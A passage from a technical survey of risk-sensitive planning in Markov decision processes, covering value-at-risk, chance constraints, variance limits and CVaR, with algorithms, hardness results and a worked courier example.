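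The other case is the exact discounted total, for which nobody knows whether an algorithm exists. It is also unknown whether an algorithm can decide a related problem, whether some infinite sequence of numbers from a fixed list has a discounted total exactly equal to a given target. Randour and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance ε. Their algorithm may give either answer when the limits are achievable only after moving each threshold by up to ε, and it answers correctly otherwise. Even with this tolerance, the problem is PP-hard for a single limit, as they conclude from Haase and Kiefer's work.

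### Maximizing a quantile

The percentile problem is much easier for long-run averages, a case Filar, Krass and Ross studied in 1995. If the agent can travel between all parts of the model, a good policy earns the same average in almost every run, so there is little risk to limit. The percentile matters when a run can get stuck in different parts. The planner then finds the parts in which the agent can stay forever, computes the best average in each, and maximizes the probability of reaching one whose average meets the target.

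For example, a company can stay in a market that earns 6 a month forever, or enter a new one that earns 10 a month with probability 0.8 and 2 otherwise. At α = 0.1, staying has the better VaR (6 versus 2). At α = 0.25, entering is better (10 versus 6), because the bad result's probability of 0.2 is below α and so doesn't affect the VaR.

Filar and colleagues left the general problem open, including discounted rewards. Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, credit Li and colleagues with the first solution in 2022, a form of value iteration that tracks the risk level. Their own method alternates between a target and a policy:

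1. Compute the VaR of the current policy and call it λ.
2. Find the policy that minimizes P[T ≤ λ], by backward induction on the state and the amount still to earn.
3. If this probability is below α, the new policy has a higher VaR, so return to the first step. Otherwise the current policy is optimal.

In the courier example with α = 0.15 and 20 subtracted for each accident, two slow trips earn 12 for certain, so λ = 12. With one fast trip and one slow trip, the total is at or below 12 with probability 0.1, and the VaR is 16. The total exceeds 16 only if the courier makes two fast trips without an accident. Two fast trips lead to at least one accident with probability 0.19, which is more than 0.15, so 16 is the best VaR.

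The plan that goes fast again after an accident also has a VaR of 16, although its worst total is −20 instead of −4, because VaR doesn't depend on how low the totals below the quantile are. VaR is also sensitive to α. At α = 0.2, the best VaR rises to 20, and the courier goes fast on both trips.

Xia and Pan also treat the VaR of the reward at a single step in the long run. For each target λ, this is an ordinary planning problem, because P[r ≤ λ] is the long-run average of a reward that is 1 when r ≤ λ and 0 otherwise. It has a stationary deterministic optimal policy. But it limits the share of steps with low reward, so it doesn't replace a limit on the probability of a low total reward.

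### Rounding the rewards

The hardness results depend on exact totals. If the user can tolerate a small error in the quantile, rounding makes the problem tractable for moderate rewards.

Suppose a run has H steps with rewards between −r_max and r_max, and each reward is rounded down to a multiple of ε/H. Each step loses less than ε/H, so a run with total reward T has a rounded total between T − ε and T. Rounding therefore never raises a quantile of a policy's total reward, and lowers it by at most ε. So a policy with the best rounded quantile has a true quantile within ε of the optimum.

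There are at most 2H²r_max/ε + 1 different rounded totals. Recording the amount still to earn lets one backward pass cover all targets, so the running time is of order

$$H^3S^2A\,\frac{r_{\max}}{\varepsilon}.$$

The computation takes about 2 × 10^13 operations, or under six hours, for a problem with 1,000 states, 10 actions, 100 steps, rewards of at most 1 in absolute value and ε = 1 (1% of the highest possible total reward). If each action has only three possible outcomes, it takes about a minute.

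The same argument fails for the probability of clearing a fixed threshold, because many runs may end exactly at that threshold. The courier can reach a total of at least 16 with probability 0.9, but at least 16.01 only with probability 0.81. In the earlier random-cost example, lowering the budget from 4 to 3.99 reduces the best probability of success from 3/4 to 1/4. Rounding guarantees only that the resulting policy reaches v − ε at least as often as the best policy reaches v. A user who needs an exact threshold can plan for v + ε, but the resulting probability of success may be well below the best achievable for v. It helps to compute the probability for several nearby thresholds before relying on it.

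### Allowing a small excess

McMahan and Zhu round costs to handle limits that must hold on every run, and the same rounding works for a chance constraint. If randomized policies are allowed, the resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy that meets the original constraint. It exceeds the budget B by more than ε with probability at most δ, so only the budget is relaxed.

Planning with deterministic policies is harder because the planner must also divide a probability allowance among the possible next states. McMahan's 2025 algorithm includes the allowance in the state along with the running cost, much as the 2024 scheme includes a value demand. The average of the next states' allowances, weighted by the probability of reaching each state, may not exceed the current allowance.

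If the courier with an allowance of 0.15 makes a fast first trip, an accident happens with probability 0.1. The accident branch needs an allowance of 1 because the bad event has already happened, so it uses 0.1 of the total. The remaining 0.05 goes to the safe branch, which has probability 0.9, so the allowance there is 0.05/0.9 ≈ 0.056. A fast second trip would need 0.1, so a deterministic courier must go slowly. As with a budget on expected cost, an agent that re-plans at this point must keep the 0.056 instead of starting from 0.15 again.

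The algorithm rounds the allowances to multiples of ε/(1 + (S + 1)H), where S is the number of augmented states. The resulting policy's cost exceeds B + ε with probability at most δ + ε, and the policy earns at least as much as the best policy that meets the exact limits. McMahan presents the algorithm as the first polynomial-time one with any guarantee for chance constraints. It requires costs of moderate size and a fixed number of constraints. If the number of constraints can grow with the model, finding even an approximately admissible policy is NP-hard.

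The proven running time is far from practical. For 10 steps, 100 states, 10 actions, costs of at most 1 and ε = 0.1, recording costs in the state raises the number of states to about 100,000, and the bound is about 10^41 operations. If randomized policies are allowed, backward induction on the rounded costs takes about a second in the same model for each value of the Lagrange multiplier. McMahan's experiments cover only the knapsack problem with a limit that every run must meet, so they don't show how the algorithm performs on chance constraints.

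Exceeding the probability limit by a small amount can also matter a lot. With δ = 0.15 and ε = 0.04, the algorithm may return a plan with two fast trips, which leads to an accident in 19% of runs. Running it with δ = 0.11 instead guarantees an accident probability of at most 0.15, and the courier still earns at least 16.4. For a limit of one failure in a thousand, ε must be well below 0.001, and the running time grows with 1/ε³.

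### A safe substitute: the union bound

By the union bound, the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. The planner can therefore replace a limit on the probability of any accident with the same limit on the expected number of accidents. The state then does not need to record whether an accident has already happened, and the planner can solve the problem with the ordinary linear program. Any policy that meets the new limit also meets the original one.

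The courier loses little by this. The coin-flip plan, which is optimal when expected accidents are limited to 0.15, earns 18 and has a 0.145 probability of at least one accident. Under the exact chance constraint, the courier can earn up to 18.4, and the extra 0.4 comes entirely from driving fast after an accident.

The bound is nearly tight when accidents are rare and independent. Over 100 steps with an accident probability of 0.001 each, the bound is 0.1 and the true probability is 0.095. At 0.01 per step, the bound is 1, which is trivial, while the true probability is 0.63. The bound is looser when violations cluster. If a robot enters a forbidden zone once in a thousand runs and stays there for 50 steps, the expected number of violations is 0.05, which is 50 times the probability of a violation. Counting only the first entry removes this error but adds one bit to the state.

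For a non-negative total cost C, Markov's inequality gives P[C ≥ B] ≤ E[C]/B, so a limit on the expected cost also limits the probability of a high cost. For example, keeping the expected cost below 50 euros keeps the probability of reaching 1,000 euros below 5%. This limit can be very conservative. It rules out an agent that spends exactly 900 euros in every run, even though that agent never reaches 1,000.

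Some planners divide δ among the steps or events in advance. With shares of 0.075 per trip, a deterministic courier can never go fast and earns 12. With shares of 0.1 and 0.05, it earns 16. If the planner limits only the sum of the risks, the optimization chooses how to divide δ, and the best deterministic plan earns 16.4, as much as under the exact chance constraint.

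## Limiting the variance of the total reward

A limit on the variance, unlike a limit on the probability of a bad outcome, accounts for how bad the outcome is. The variance is the average squared distance between the total reward and its mean, so a run that ends 20 below the mean counts four times as much as one that ends 10 below. But a run that ends 20 above the mean counts as much as one that ends 20 below, so the limit also penalizes unusually high rewards.

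Let W be the total reward. The planner can maximize E[W] while keeping Var(W) at or below a limit v, or maximize E[W] − λ·Var(W) for a chosen weight λ. Both problems are much harder than maximizing E[W] alone.

### Why backward induction fails

The courier's totals, with 20 subtracted for each accident, have the following means and variances.

| Plan | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, slow | 12 | 0 |
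| One slow, one fast | 14 | 36 |
| Fast, then fast only after an accident | 14.2 | 32.76 |
| Fast, then fast only if the first trip went well | 15.8 | 75.96 |
| Fast, fast | 16 | 72 |

The third plan beats the second on both counts, although its courier drives fast a second time only after a crash. It can end at −20, while the second plan never ends below −4. The third plan still has the lower variance because a courier that has crashed is already far below the mean, and a fast second trip usually brings it closer. After an accident, the average squared distance from a mean of 14.2 is 298 if the second trip is fast and 331 if it is slow. For the same reason, always driving fast beats the plan that slows down after an accident.

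If the mean were below 6, the slow trip would give the smaller squared distance. The best action after an accident therefore depends on the mean, and so on what the courier earns in runs without an accident. Backward induction can't take this into account because it chooses the action in each state before computing the mean.

In symbols, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(W)=\mathbb E[W^2]-(\mathbb E[W])^2.$$

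The first term is an average over runs, but the second is the square of an average, so the variance of a mixture of plans can differ from the average of their variances. If the courier flips a coin to choose between the first and third plans, the average of the two variances is 16.38, but the variance of the mixture is 17.59 because the plans have different means.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that an agent with unexpectedly high early rewards may seek losses later to keep the variance small. With the weighted objective, extra reward lowers the objective once the total exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2λ). Piribauer, Sankur and Baier (2022), in *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem*, study runs that collect non-negative rewards until they reach a target. They prove that above a certain total, an optimal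 policy can switch to minimizing its expected further reward.

This behaviour makes sense if too much is as bad as too little, as in Mannor and Tsitsiklis's example of a machine that deposits material on components that should all be alike. When the total measures money or accidents, the behaviour usually means that the requirement is faulty.

### When randomness and memory help

Mannor and Tsitsiklis study finite-horizon problems and compare policies that use different amounts of information. A policy may depend only on the time and the current state, or also on the total reward so far, or on the entire history. In each case it can be deterministic or randomized.

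A one-step example shows that randomizing can help. Action a gives reward 0, and action b gives a random reward with mean 1 and variance 1. If the variance may be at most 1/2, a deterministic policy must choose a and earns 0. A policy that chooses b with probability p has mean reward p and variance 2p − p², so its mean reward can reach about 0.29.

Knowing past rewards also helps. In a second example, the agent can stop with nothing or accept a first reward that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it accepts, it can then take or decline a second reward of 1. Suppose the variance must be zero. An agent that can't see its total has to stop at the start, because the first reward adds variance that the second decision can't remove. An agent that sees its total can take the second reward only if the first was 0, so it earns exactly 1 in every run.

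Under that policy, the agent refuses the second reward whenever it was lucky with the first. If it always took the second reward, it would never earn less than 1 and would earn 2 half the time, but the variance would be 1/4. With the weighted objective, refusing is optimal for any λ above 2.

A deterministic policy can benefit from remembering even irrelevant events. In a third example, the agent passes through one of two states that have no effect on later rewards, then chooses between a and b. By choosing b only after the less likely state, it uses the past in place of a coin flip. Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that a randomized policy needs to know only the time, the state and the total reward so far.

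### Two hardness proofs

Finding a policy that meets a variance limit is NP-hard for all of these policy classes. The proof again uses the problem of splitting a list of integers into two parts with equal sums. It constructs a process that, with probability 1/2, ends immediately with a reward of zero. Otherwise, the agent goes through the integers one by one and chooses whether to gain or lose each amount.

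Half the runs end at zero, so the variance can be zero only if the other runs do too, which requires an equal split. The numbers 10, 20 and 40 have no equal split, so the total closest to zero is 10 or −10, and the smallest possible variance is 25. The question is hard even with no requirement for the mean. Randomizing does not help, because a deterministic policy always attains the smallest variance.

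The integers in this proof can be large, so it does not exclude a pseudo-polynomial algorithm. For policies that see only the time and the state, Mannor and Tsitsiklis exclude such an algorithm, unless P = NP, with a second proof based on 3-SAT. As in Gan and Mandal's proof for stationary policies, the agent usually goes to a random clause, chooses one part of it, and moves to that part's variable. It gains 1 if the part is a plain variable and loses 1 if it contains "not". At the variable, the agent gains or loses 1 again, and the run ends. With a small probability, the run instead ends at the start with a total of zero.

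For the variance to be zero, the two rewards must cancel in every run. So the agent's choice at a variable must be a loss for every clause that reaches it through the plain variable, and a gain for every clause that reaches it through "not". If a loss stands for "true" and a gain for "false", these choices form an assignment that satisfies every clause. A zero-variance policy exists exactly when the formula can be satisfied. Because all rewards are 1, 0 or −1, the problem is strongly NP-hard, and rounding the rewards can't make it easy.

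This model is easy for an agent that can see its total reward so far, because the agent can always choose the reward that brings the total back to zero. As with subprocess limits, the problem is hard here because the policy is not allowed to use the past.

### Planning with the first two moments

Although the variance is not linear, E[W] and E[W²] both are. Mannor and Tsitsiklis therefore add the total so far to the state and write the linear program for the occupancy measure of the larger model. If z(w) is the probability that a run ends with total w, a policy with mean m and variance at most v must satisfy

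$$\sum_w w\,z(w)=m,\qquad \sum_w w^2z(w)\le v+m^2.$$

For a fixed mean m, the conditions on the mean and variance are both linear. If rewards are whole numbers between −K and K over T steps, the accumulated reward can take at most 2KT + 1 values in each state. The linear program can then be used to decide in pseudo-polynomial time whether a randomized policy can have mean m and a variance within the limit.

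The achievable pairs of E[W] and E[W²] form a convex polygon. For the courier, the lower boundary of the polygon has corners at (12, 144), (14.2, 234.4) and (16, 328). These are the corners for the all-slow plan, the plan that drives fast on the first trip and then again only after an accident, and the all-fast plan. At a mean of 15, the lowest E[W²] is 276, so the smallest variance is 276 − 15² = 51. The courier achieves it by driving fast on the first trip and after an accident, and with probability 4/9 after a safe first trip. The only deterministic plans with a mean of at least 15 have variances of 72 and 75.96.

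A requirement that the mean be at least m is harder, because the right-hand side of the second condition then contains an unknown square. Mannor and Tsitsiklis approximate the answer in three steps:

1. Divide the range of possible means into intervals of width δ = ε/(3KT), where ε is the allowed error.
2. For each interval, use a linear program to find the smallest E[W²] with a mean in that interval, and subtract the square of the interval's upper end.
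3. Take the smallest result among the intervals that reach m or more.

The corresponding policy misses the required mean by at most δ, and its variance is at most ε above the smallest possible. The running time is polynomial in K and 1/ε. For ten steps, rewards of −1, 0 or 1 and ε = 0.1, the range of means is divided into about 6,000 intervals, and each linear program covers up to 21 totals per state. Fractional rewards must first be rounded, in this example to multiples of 0.00025, which can result in 80,000 totals per state.

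Mannor and Tsitsiklis expect a different method to be faster in practice. Like value-set iteration, it works backwards, computing the polygon of achievable pairs for every state and total, and it simplifies each polygon to about 1/ε corners. They left open whether any pseudo-polynomial algorithm can find the exact smallest variance for a required mean. Even without a required mean, they settled this only for deciding whether the variance can be zero.

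### Guessing the mean

The weighted objective allows a simpler procedure, because the variance is the smallest average squared distance from any fixed number y, and that number is the mean. Hence

$$\max_\pi\big[\mathbb E[W]-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(W)\big]=\max_y\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\big[W-\lambda(W-y)^2\big].$$

For a fixed y, the inner problem is an ordinary MDP whose states are pairs of the original state and the amount still to earn, with a final penalty of λ times the square of that amount at the end. Backward induction solves it and returns a deterministic policy. In *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, Xia and Yu (2025) set y to the current policy's mean total reward, solve the inner problem for that y, and repeat until the policy stops changing.

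Each change of policy improves the objective, and the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds. But it guarantees only a local optimum, and in the courier example with λ = 0.06 it can miss the best plan. Starting from two slow trips gives y = 12. The slow plan then scores 12 and the plan that speeds up after an accident scores 11.94, so the algorithm stops. Starting from two fast trips gives y = 16, and the plan that speeds up after an accident scores best, at 12.04. The next round uses y = 14.2 and keeps this plan, whose true objective value is 12.23, compared with 12 for the slow plan.

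Xia and Yu prove that the algorithm finds the global optimum if the states and actions are continuous, the set of allowed combinations is convex, and both the next state and the reward are linear in the state and action. Choosing a portfolio over several periods meets these conditions. In their four-period example, the algorithm reached a mean of 10.1 from each of five starting guesses between 2 and 20, which matches the value from the known exact formula. In their inventory example, it found only local optima.

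A planner can get a global guarantee by trying many values of y. If the values are δ apart, one of them is within δ/2 of the best policy's mean, and the policy found with that value falls short of the optimum by at most λδ²/4. With whole-number rewards, a single backward pass covers every whole-number value of y, because the state already records the amount still to earn. For 1,000 states, 10 actions, 100 steps and rewards from 0 to 10, the pass takes about half an hour at a billion operations per second, and the loss is at most λ/4. In the courier example, the loss is at most 0.015, and trying only y = 14 is enough to find the best plan.

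The weighted objective has the same weakness as a fixed penalty for accidents. The courier's best plan is to always go fast when λ is below about 0.046, to go fast only after an accident when λ is between about 0.046 and 0.067, and to always go slow when λ is higher. No value of λ leads the planner to choose the randomized plan with mean 15 and variance 51.

Piribauer and colleagues prove that deciding whether the weighted objective can reach a given value is EXP-hard when runs have no fixed length and last until a target, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem exactly. They also show that the problem is in NEXP, which means that every yes-answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in exponential time.

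As with a limit on expected cost, the agent must not re-plan midway with a fresh limit. If the variance limit is 36, the best deterministic plan has mean 14.2 and goes slowly after a safe first trip. But a single fast trip has variance 36, so a courier that re-plans after the first trip with a fresh limit goes fast on the second, whatever happened on the first. Its total reward then has variance 72, twice the limit. An objective is called time-inconsistent if the best plan changes in this way during a run.

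### When the mean is already fixed

Variance is much easier to handle when it is used only to choose among policies with the same mean. Piribauer and colleagues show that a planner can find, in polynomial time, a policy with the smallest variance among all those that maximize the expected total reward before reaching a target. This policy can be stationary and deterministic.

Xia (2017), in *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, covers discounted rewards and a mean that need not be the maximum, but the user must specify the expected future reward m(s) for every state s. An action is then allowed in state s only if

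$$r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,m(s')=m(s).$$

Every combination of allowed actions gives the specified means, so the planner can choose the action in each state separately. Minimizing the variance is then an ordinary MDP with discount factor γ², which policy iteration can solve. The penalty for an action is γ² times the variance of m(s′) over the possible next states. However, few models have several actions that satisfy the equation exactly, especially if the rewards and probabilities are estimates. Fixing the mean only at the start would give the planner more choice, but it could no longer choose each state's action separately.

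### Variance of the reward per step

For a system that runs indefinitely, the user may care more about steady rewards than about the total. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2013), in *Trading Performance for Stability in Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish three kinds of long-run variance. Their example is a video stream that delivers 6 megabits every third second and nothing in between. Every run averages 2 megabits per second, so the variance between the averages of different runs is zero, but the variance within each run is 8 and the picture may stutter.

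| Variance | What it measures | Deciding whether a policy meets limits on mean and variance | Approximate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Differences between the long-run averages of different runs | In PSPACE | Pseudo-polynomial |
| Local | Differences between the steps of a run and that run's own average | In NP | In NP |
| Hybrid | Differences between the steps and the average over all runs | In NP | Polynomial |

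Meeting limits on both the long-run mean and variance can require a randomized policy with memory, but two or three memory states are enough. For all three kinds of long-run variance, Brázdil and colleagues find the best mean with zero variance in polynomial time, whereas for the total reward, even deciding whether zero variance is possible is NP-hard. In the long-run problems, the policy does not need to track the total, because any single reward's effect on a long-run average vanishes over time.

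*Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Xia and Ma, 2023) gives an algorithm that globally maximizes the long-run mean reward per step minus λ times the variance of that reward. It assumes that every stationary deterministic policy settles into a single recurring set of states. For a guess y at the mean reward, the inner problem is an ordinary MDP on the original states with reward r − λ(r − y)².

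If the best policy for the guess y has mean μ, no policy whose mean is at least as close to y can have a better true objective value. Its penalty for the distance between its mean and y would be no larger, so if its true value were higher, it would have been the best policy for y instead. The algorithm can therefore discard every mean within |y − μ| of y. It then takes the midpoint of a remaining interval as the next guess. When no interval is left, the best policy found so far is optimal.

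In the worst case, Xia and Ma's algorithm has to solve 2n + 1 ordinary MDPs, where n is the number of deterministic policies, which would be worse than trying every policy. In an inventory problem with 120 policies, it finished after solving six MDPs. That problem has three local optima, with costs of 4.500, 5.376 and 6.382, and an earlier local method could stop at any of them.

A limit on the variance of the reward at each step does not replace a limit on the variance of the total reward. Suppose an agent gains or loses 1 at each step with equal probability, so the variance per step is 1. Over 100 steps, the total has variance 100 if the steps are independent, but 10,000 if a single coin flip decides them all, because the total is then either 100 or −100.

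## Optimizing the average of the worst outcomes (CVaR)

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average total over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Unlike the variance, it doesn't penalize unusually good runs. At α = 1 it is the mean, and as α falls towards 0 it approaches the worst possible total.

When an outcome lies across the boundary of the worst α fraction, only part of its probability counts. Suppose the courier makes one slow trip and one fast trip, with 20 subtracted for an accident, and α is 0.48. The total is −4 with probability 0.1 and 16 otherwise. The worst 48% of outcomes consist of the 10% that end at −4 and another 38% that end at 16, so the CVaR is (0.1 × (−4) + 0.38 × 16)/0.48, or about 11.83.

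### One threshold and an ordinary MDP

The definition refers to the worst outcomes, and which outcomes are worst depends on the policy. A formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev replaces this dependence with a search over a single number z:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(W)=\max_z\Big[z-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[(z-W)^+\big]\Big],$$

where W is the total reward and (z − W)⁺ is the shortfall, the amount by which W falls below z, or zero if it doesn't.

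Raising z slightly raises the first term by the same amount and the second by P[W < z]/α times that amount. The expression therefore grows as long as fewer than a fraction α of runs end below z, and it peaks when z is the value-at-risk (VaR) at level α. At that point the expected shortfall is α times the gap between z and the average of the worst outcomes, so dividing it by α and subtracting the result from z gives that average.

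The planner must now maximize over both the policy and z. The order of two maximizations doesn't matter, so it can fix z first and find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall below z. Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that this inner problem is an ordinary MDP once the state includes a running total.

1. Add to the state the amount still to earn, y, which starts at z and falls by each reward received.
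2. Compute the smallest expected shortfall with n steps to go by backward induction:

$$U_n(s,y)=\min_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,U_{n-1}\big(s',\,y-r(s,a)\big),\qquad U_0(s,y)=\max(y,0).$$

3. Choose the z that maximizes z − U_H(s₀, z)/α, where s₀ is the initial state and H the horizon.

The agent then starts with y = z, subtracts each reward from y, and looks up its action in the table. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses this construction and notes that some deterministic policy is optimal, since randomizing can't lower an expected shortfall.

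The third step only has to try values of z that are possible totals, because for any fixed policy the expression is piecewise linear in z, with breakpoints only at totals that policy can produce. It should try all of them, since the best value over all policies can have several peaks, and a search that stops when the value starts to fall may stop too early.

Like other methods that track a running total, this one is pseudo-polynomial when rewards are whole numbers. Its running time is of order H·S²·A·D, where D is the number of possible values for the amount still to earn. The table can leave out amounts larger than the agent can still earn, because every outcome then falls short and the agent maximizes its expected reward.

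Fractional or large rewards need the rounding used for VaR. This rounding also lowers the CVaR of any policy by at most the chosen error, and the time bound is the same.

With discounting and no last step, the agent also divides the remaining amount by γ after each step. The only penalty is the final shortfall, so earlier steps give value iteration little information. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) spreads the penalty over the run without changing the objective. Its method converges from any starting guess, and the paper bounds the error from using a uniform grid of amounts.

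### The courier and the worst 48%

| Plan | Totals (probability) | Average of the worst 48% |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, slow | 12 (1) | 12 |
| One slow, one fast | 16 (0.9), −4 (0.1) | 11.83 |
| Fast, then fast only after an accident | 16 (0.9), 0 (0.09), −20 (0.01) | 12.25 |
| Fast, then fast only if the first trip went well | 20 (0.81), 0 (0.09), −4 (0.1) | 11.25 |
| Fast, fast | 20 (0.81), 0 (0.18), −20 (0.01) | 11.67 |

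The best plan again goes fast after an accident. Backward induction finds it with z = 16. After an accident on the first trip, the courier is at −10 and needs 26 more to reach 16. A slow trip leaves a shortfall of 20, and a fast one leaves an average shortfall of 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 36 = 18. After a safe first trip, the courier needs only 6 more. A slow trip earns exactly that, and a fast one leaves an average shortfall of 1.6. The expected shortfall of the whole plan is therefore 0.1 × 18 = 1.8, and its CVaR is 16 − 1.8/0.48 = 12.25.

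The other thresholds worth trying are 12 and 20, which give values of 12 and 11.67. A threshold below 12 gives a value no higher than the threshold itself. Between 12 and 16 the best value drops to about 10.3 before it rises again, so a search that raises the threshold from below 12 for as long as the value improves would stop at 12 and return the all-slow plan.

The table of shortfalls doesn't depend on α, which is used only in the final search, so one backward pass is enough for every α. For the courier, the best CVaR is the largest of 12, 16 − 1.8/α and 20 − 4/α. The courier should always go slowly if α is below 0.45, go fast again only after an accident if α is between 0.45 and 0.55, and always go fast if α is higher.

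Now suppose the courier has had an accident on the first trip and replans the second, again maximizing the average of the worst 48% of outcomes. A slow trip earns 6. A fast trip earns 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, so its worst 48% averages (0.1 × (−10) + 0.38 × 10)/0.48 ≈ 5.83. The courier now prefers the slow trip, although the plan that was best at the start was to take the fast one, so CVaR is time-inconsistent.

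This is because only 10% of runs have an accident on the first trip. If we evaluate from the start, all of these runs are in the worst 48% whatever happens next, so only the average of their second trip matters, and a fast trip is worth 8 on average. If we evaluate again right after the accident, the worst 48% is taken over only the runs that continue from there, so a second accident counts more than twice as much as it does in the average.

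A courier that re-plans also goes slowly after a safe first trip, so it always goes fast once and then slowly. Its CVaR is 11.83, less than the 12 it would get by never going fast. For α between 0.5 and 0.55, the re-planning courier instead makes its mistake after a safe trip, going fast when it should go slowly. To avoid both mistakes, the courier has to keep track of the amount still to earn, 26 or 6, rather than start again from α.

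### Using CVaR as a limit, and what it leaves out

Some users want the highest expected reward subject to a CVaR of at least c. For a fixed z, the CVaR constraint becomes a limit on expected cost in the larger MDP, where the cost is the final shortfall and the budget is α(z − c). The planner solves the expected-cost linear program for each z and keeps the best result. If the courier's worst 48% must average at least 12, the best threshold is again 16 and the shortfall budget is 0.48 × 4 = 1.92. The courier goes fast first, goes fast again after an accident, and goes fast with probability 1/12 after a safe trip. The mean total is 14.35, compared with 14.2 for the best deterministic plan that meets the CVaR constraint.

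The courier goes fast after a crash under CVaR too, even though CVaR counts a second accident, which the chance constraint ignores. If the penalty for each accident were 50 instead of 20, a fast trip would be worth 5 on average, and the courier would slow down after an accident. But CVaR is an ordinary average within the worst fraction of runs, so a planner who wants to put extra weight on avoiding the very worst runs needs a smaller α or a heavier penalty.

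Reward above the threshold doesn't improve the objective. Once an agent has reached the threshold, all actions that keep it at or above that level have the same value, so backward induction may pick a wasteful one. The planner should break such ties by expected reward.

When a project earns a reward only if it succeeds, plans with very different success probabilities can have the same CVaR. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) proves that for a non-negative reward, the CVaR is positive exactly when the probability of earning nothing is below α. At α = 0.1, every plan with a success probability of 0.9 or less therefore has a CVaR of 0, so a plan that succeeds 85% of the time scores the same as one that always fails. If no plan succeeds more than 90% of the time, the planner needs a larger α or a different objective.

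Meggendorfer (2022), in *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path*, warns against maximizing VaR first and then choosing the plan with the best CVaR among the winners, because a small improvement in the quantile can come with a much worse tail. The courier's highest VaR at α = 0.48 is 20, and the best CVaR among the plans that reach it is 11.67, which is lower than the CVaR of two slow trips.

Papers also differ in their conventions: some write 0.95 for what others call 0.05, and some treat W as a cost. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that one published method optimizes a different quantity under the name CVaR. When applied to rewards, that method's formula averages the best outcomes.

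### Splitting the risk level

Xia and Pan divide the work on CVaR in MDPs into two approaches, threshold search and a method that records a risk level instead of a running total. The second method starts from another way of writing CVaR, in which an imaginary opponent may multiply the probability of any run by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still add up to one. The opponent puts as much weight as possible on the worst runs, and the resulting expected total is the CVaR.

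*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) shows that the opponent can equally well act step by step. At each step it multiplies the transition probabilities by factors whose product along any run can't exceed 1/α. A policy with a high CVaR is therefore also robust to model errors, provided the errors can't all be extreme in the same run.

Against the courier's best plan, the opponent raises the probability of an accident on the first trip from 0.1 to 0.1/0.48 ≈ 0.208. This is the largest increase allowed, so after an accident the second trip keeps its true accident probability, and the risk level is 1, the ordinary mean. After a safe first trip, the risk level is about 0.42. The average of the two levels, weighted by the true probabilities, is the original level: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.42 ≈ 0.48.

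Pflug and Pichler had proved that the CVaR of a given policy decomposes in this way. Chow and colleagues turned the decomposition into a planning method. Their state is a pair (s, β) of a state and a risk level, and in the notation used here, for a finite horizon without discounting, the recurrence is

$$V_n(s,\beta)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\min_{\xi}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\xi(s')\,V_{n-1}\big(s',\,\beta\,\xi(s')\big)\Big],$$

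where the factors ξ(s′) lie between 0 and 1/β and the adjusted probabilities P·ξ sum to one.

Tracking a risk level is attractive because it always lies between 0 and 1, while a running total may take a huge number of values. Chow and colleagues computed V at a few risk levels per state, interpolated between them, and bounded the error. They tested the method on path planning in a grid with thousands of states. They also claimed that the method gives the optimal policy for all risk levels and starting states at once.

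### Why the split can miss the best policy

Hau and colleagues refuted the claim of optimality with a one-step example. The run starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and α is 0.5. State 2 gives a reward of 10. In state 1, the agent can choose a certain reward of 0 or a gamble that gives 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4.

If the agent takes the certain option, every run in the worst half earns 0, so the CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half contains all the losses and some of the runs that earn 10, and the CVaR is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. The certain option is therefore best.

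The recurrence gives 4. Let ζ be the weight that the opponent puts on state 1, which in this example is also the risk level there. The certain option is worth 10(1 − ζ) overall, which falls as ζ rises. But once ζ exceeds 0.6, the gamble has the higher CVaR at risk level ζ, so the recurrence switches to it and the value rises, reaching 40 at ζ = 1. The opponent therefore chooses ζ = 0.6, where the value is 10(1 − 0.6) = 4.

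The recurrence is wrong because it reverses the order of moves. A real policy must choose an action in state 1 before the opponent picks the worst weights for that action. In the recurrence, the opponent picks the weights first and the agent responds. The agent does at least as well moving second, so the recurrence never gives less than the true optimum, and it gives more whenever the order affects the result. Threshold search avoids this error because it only swaps the order of two maximizations, which doesn't change the result.

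The policy can also be wrong. At a risk level of 0.6, the two actions in state 1 tie. If the agent breaks the tie by choosing the gamble, its policy has a CVaR of −14, but the planner computes 4. A finer grid of risk levels does not remove this gap, because it exists even when the recurrence is solved exactly.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failure to the evaluation of policies that depend on the risk level. To find the true CVaR of the agent that takes the certain option, the opponent must put all its weight on state 1. That corresponds to a risk level of 1, at which the same policy would gamble. The recurrence therefore never evaluates the certain option under the weights that are worst for it. Godbout and Durand prove that the reported value is always at least as high as the policy's true CVaR, so any error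 makes the policy look safer than it is. If a policy doesn't depend on the risk level, this conflict can't arise and the evaluation is exact.

They also show that no repair can produce a single policy over states and risk levels that is optimal for every starting level. In their example, the best plans for starting levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with risk level 0.5, but each needs a different action there. They recommend computing a policy for each level of interest. Threshold search with a full table does this with no extra computation, since each level only changes the starting amount.

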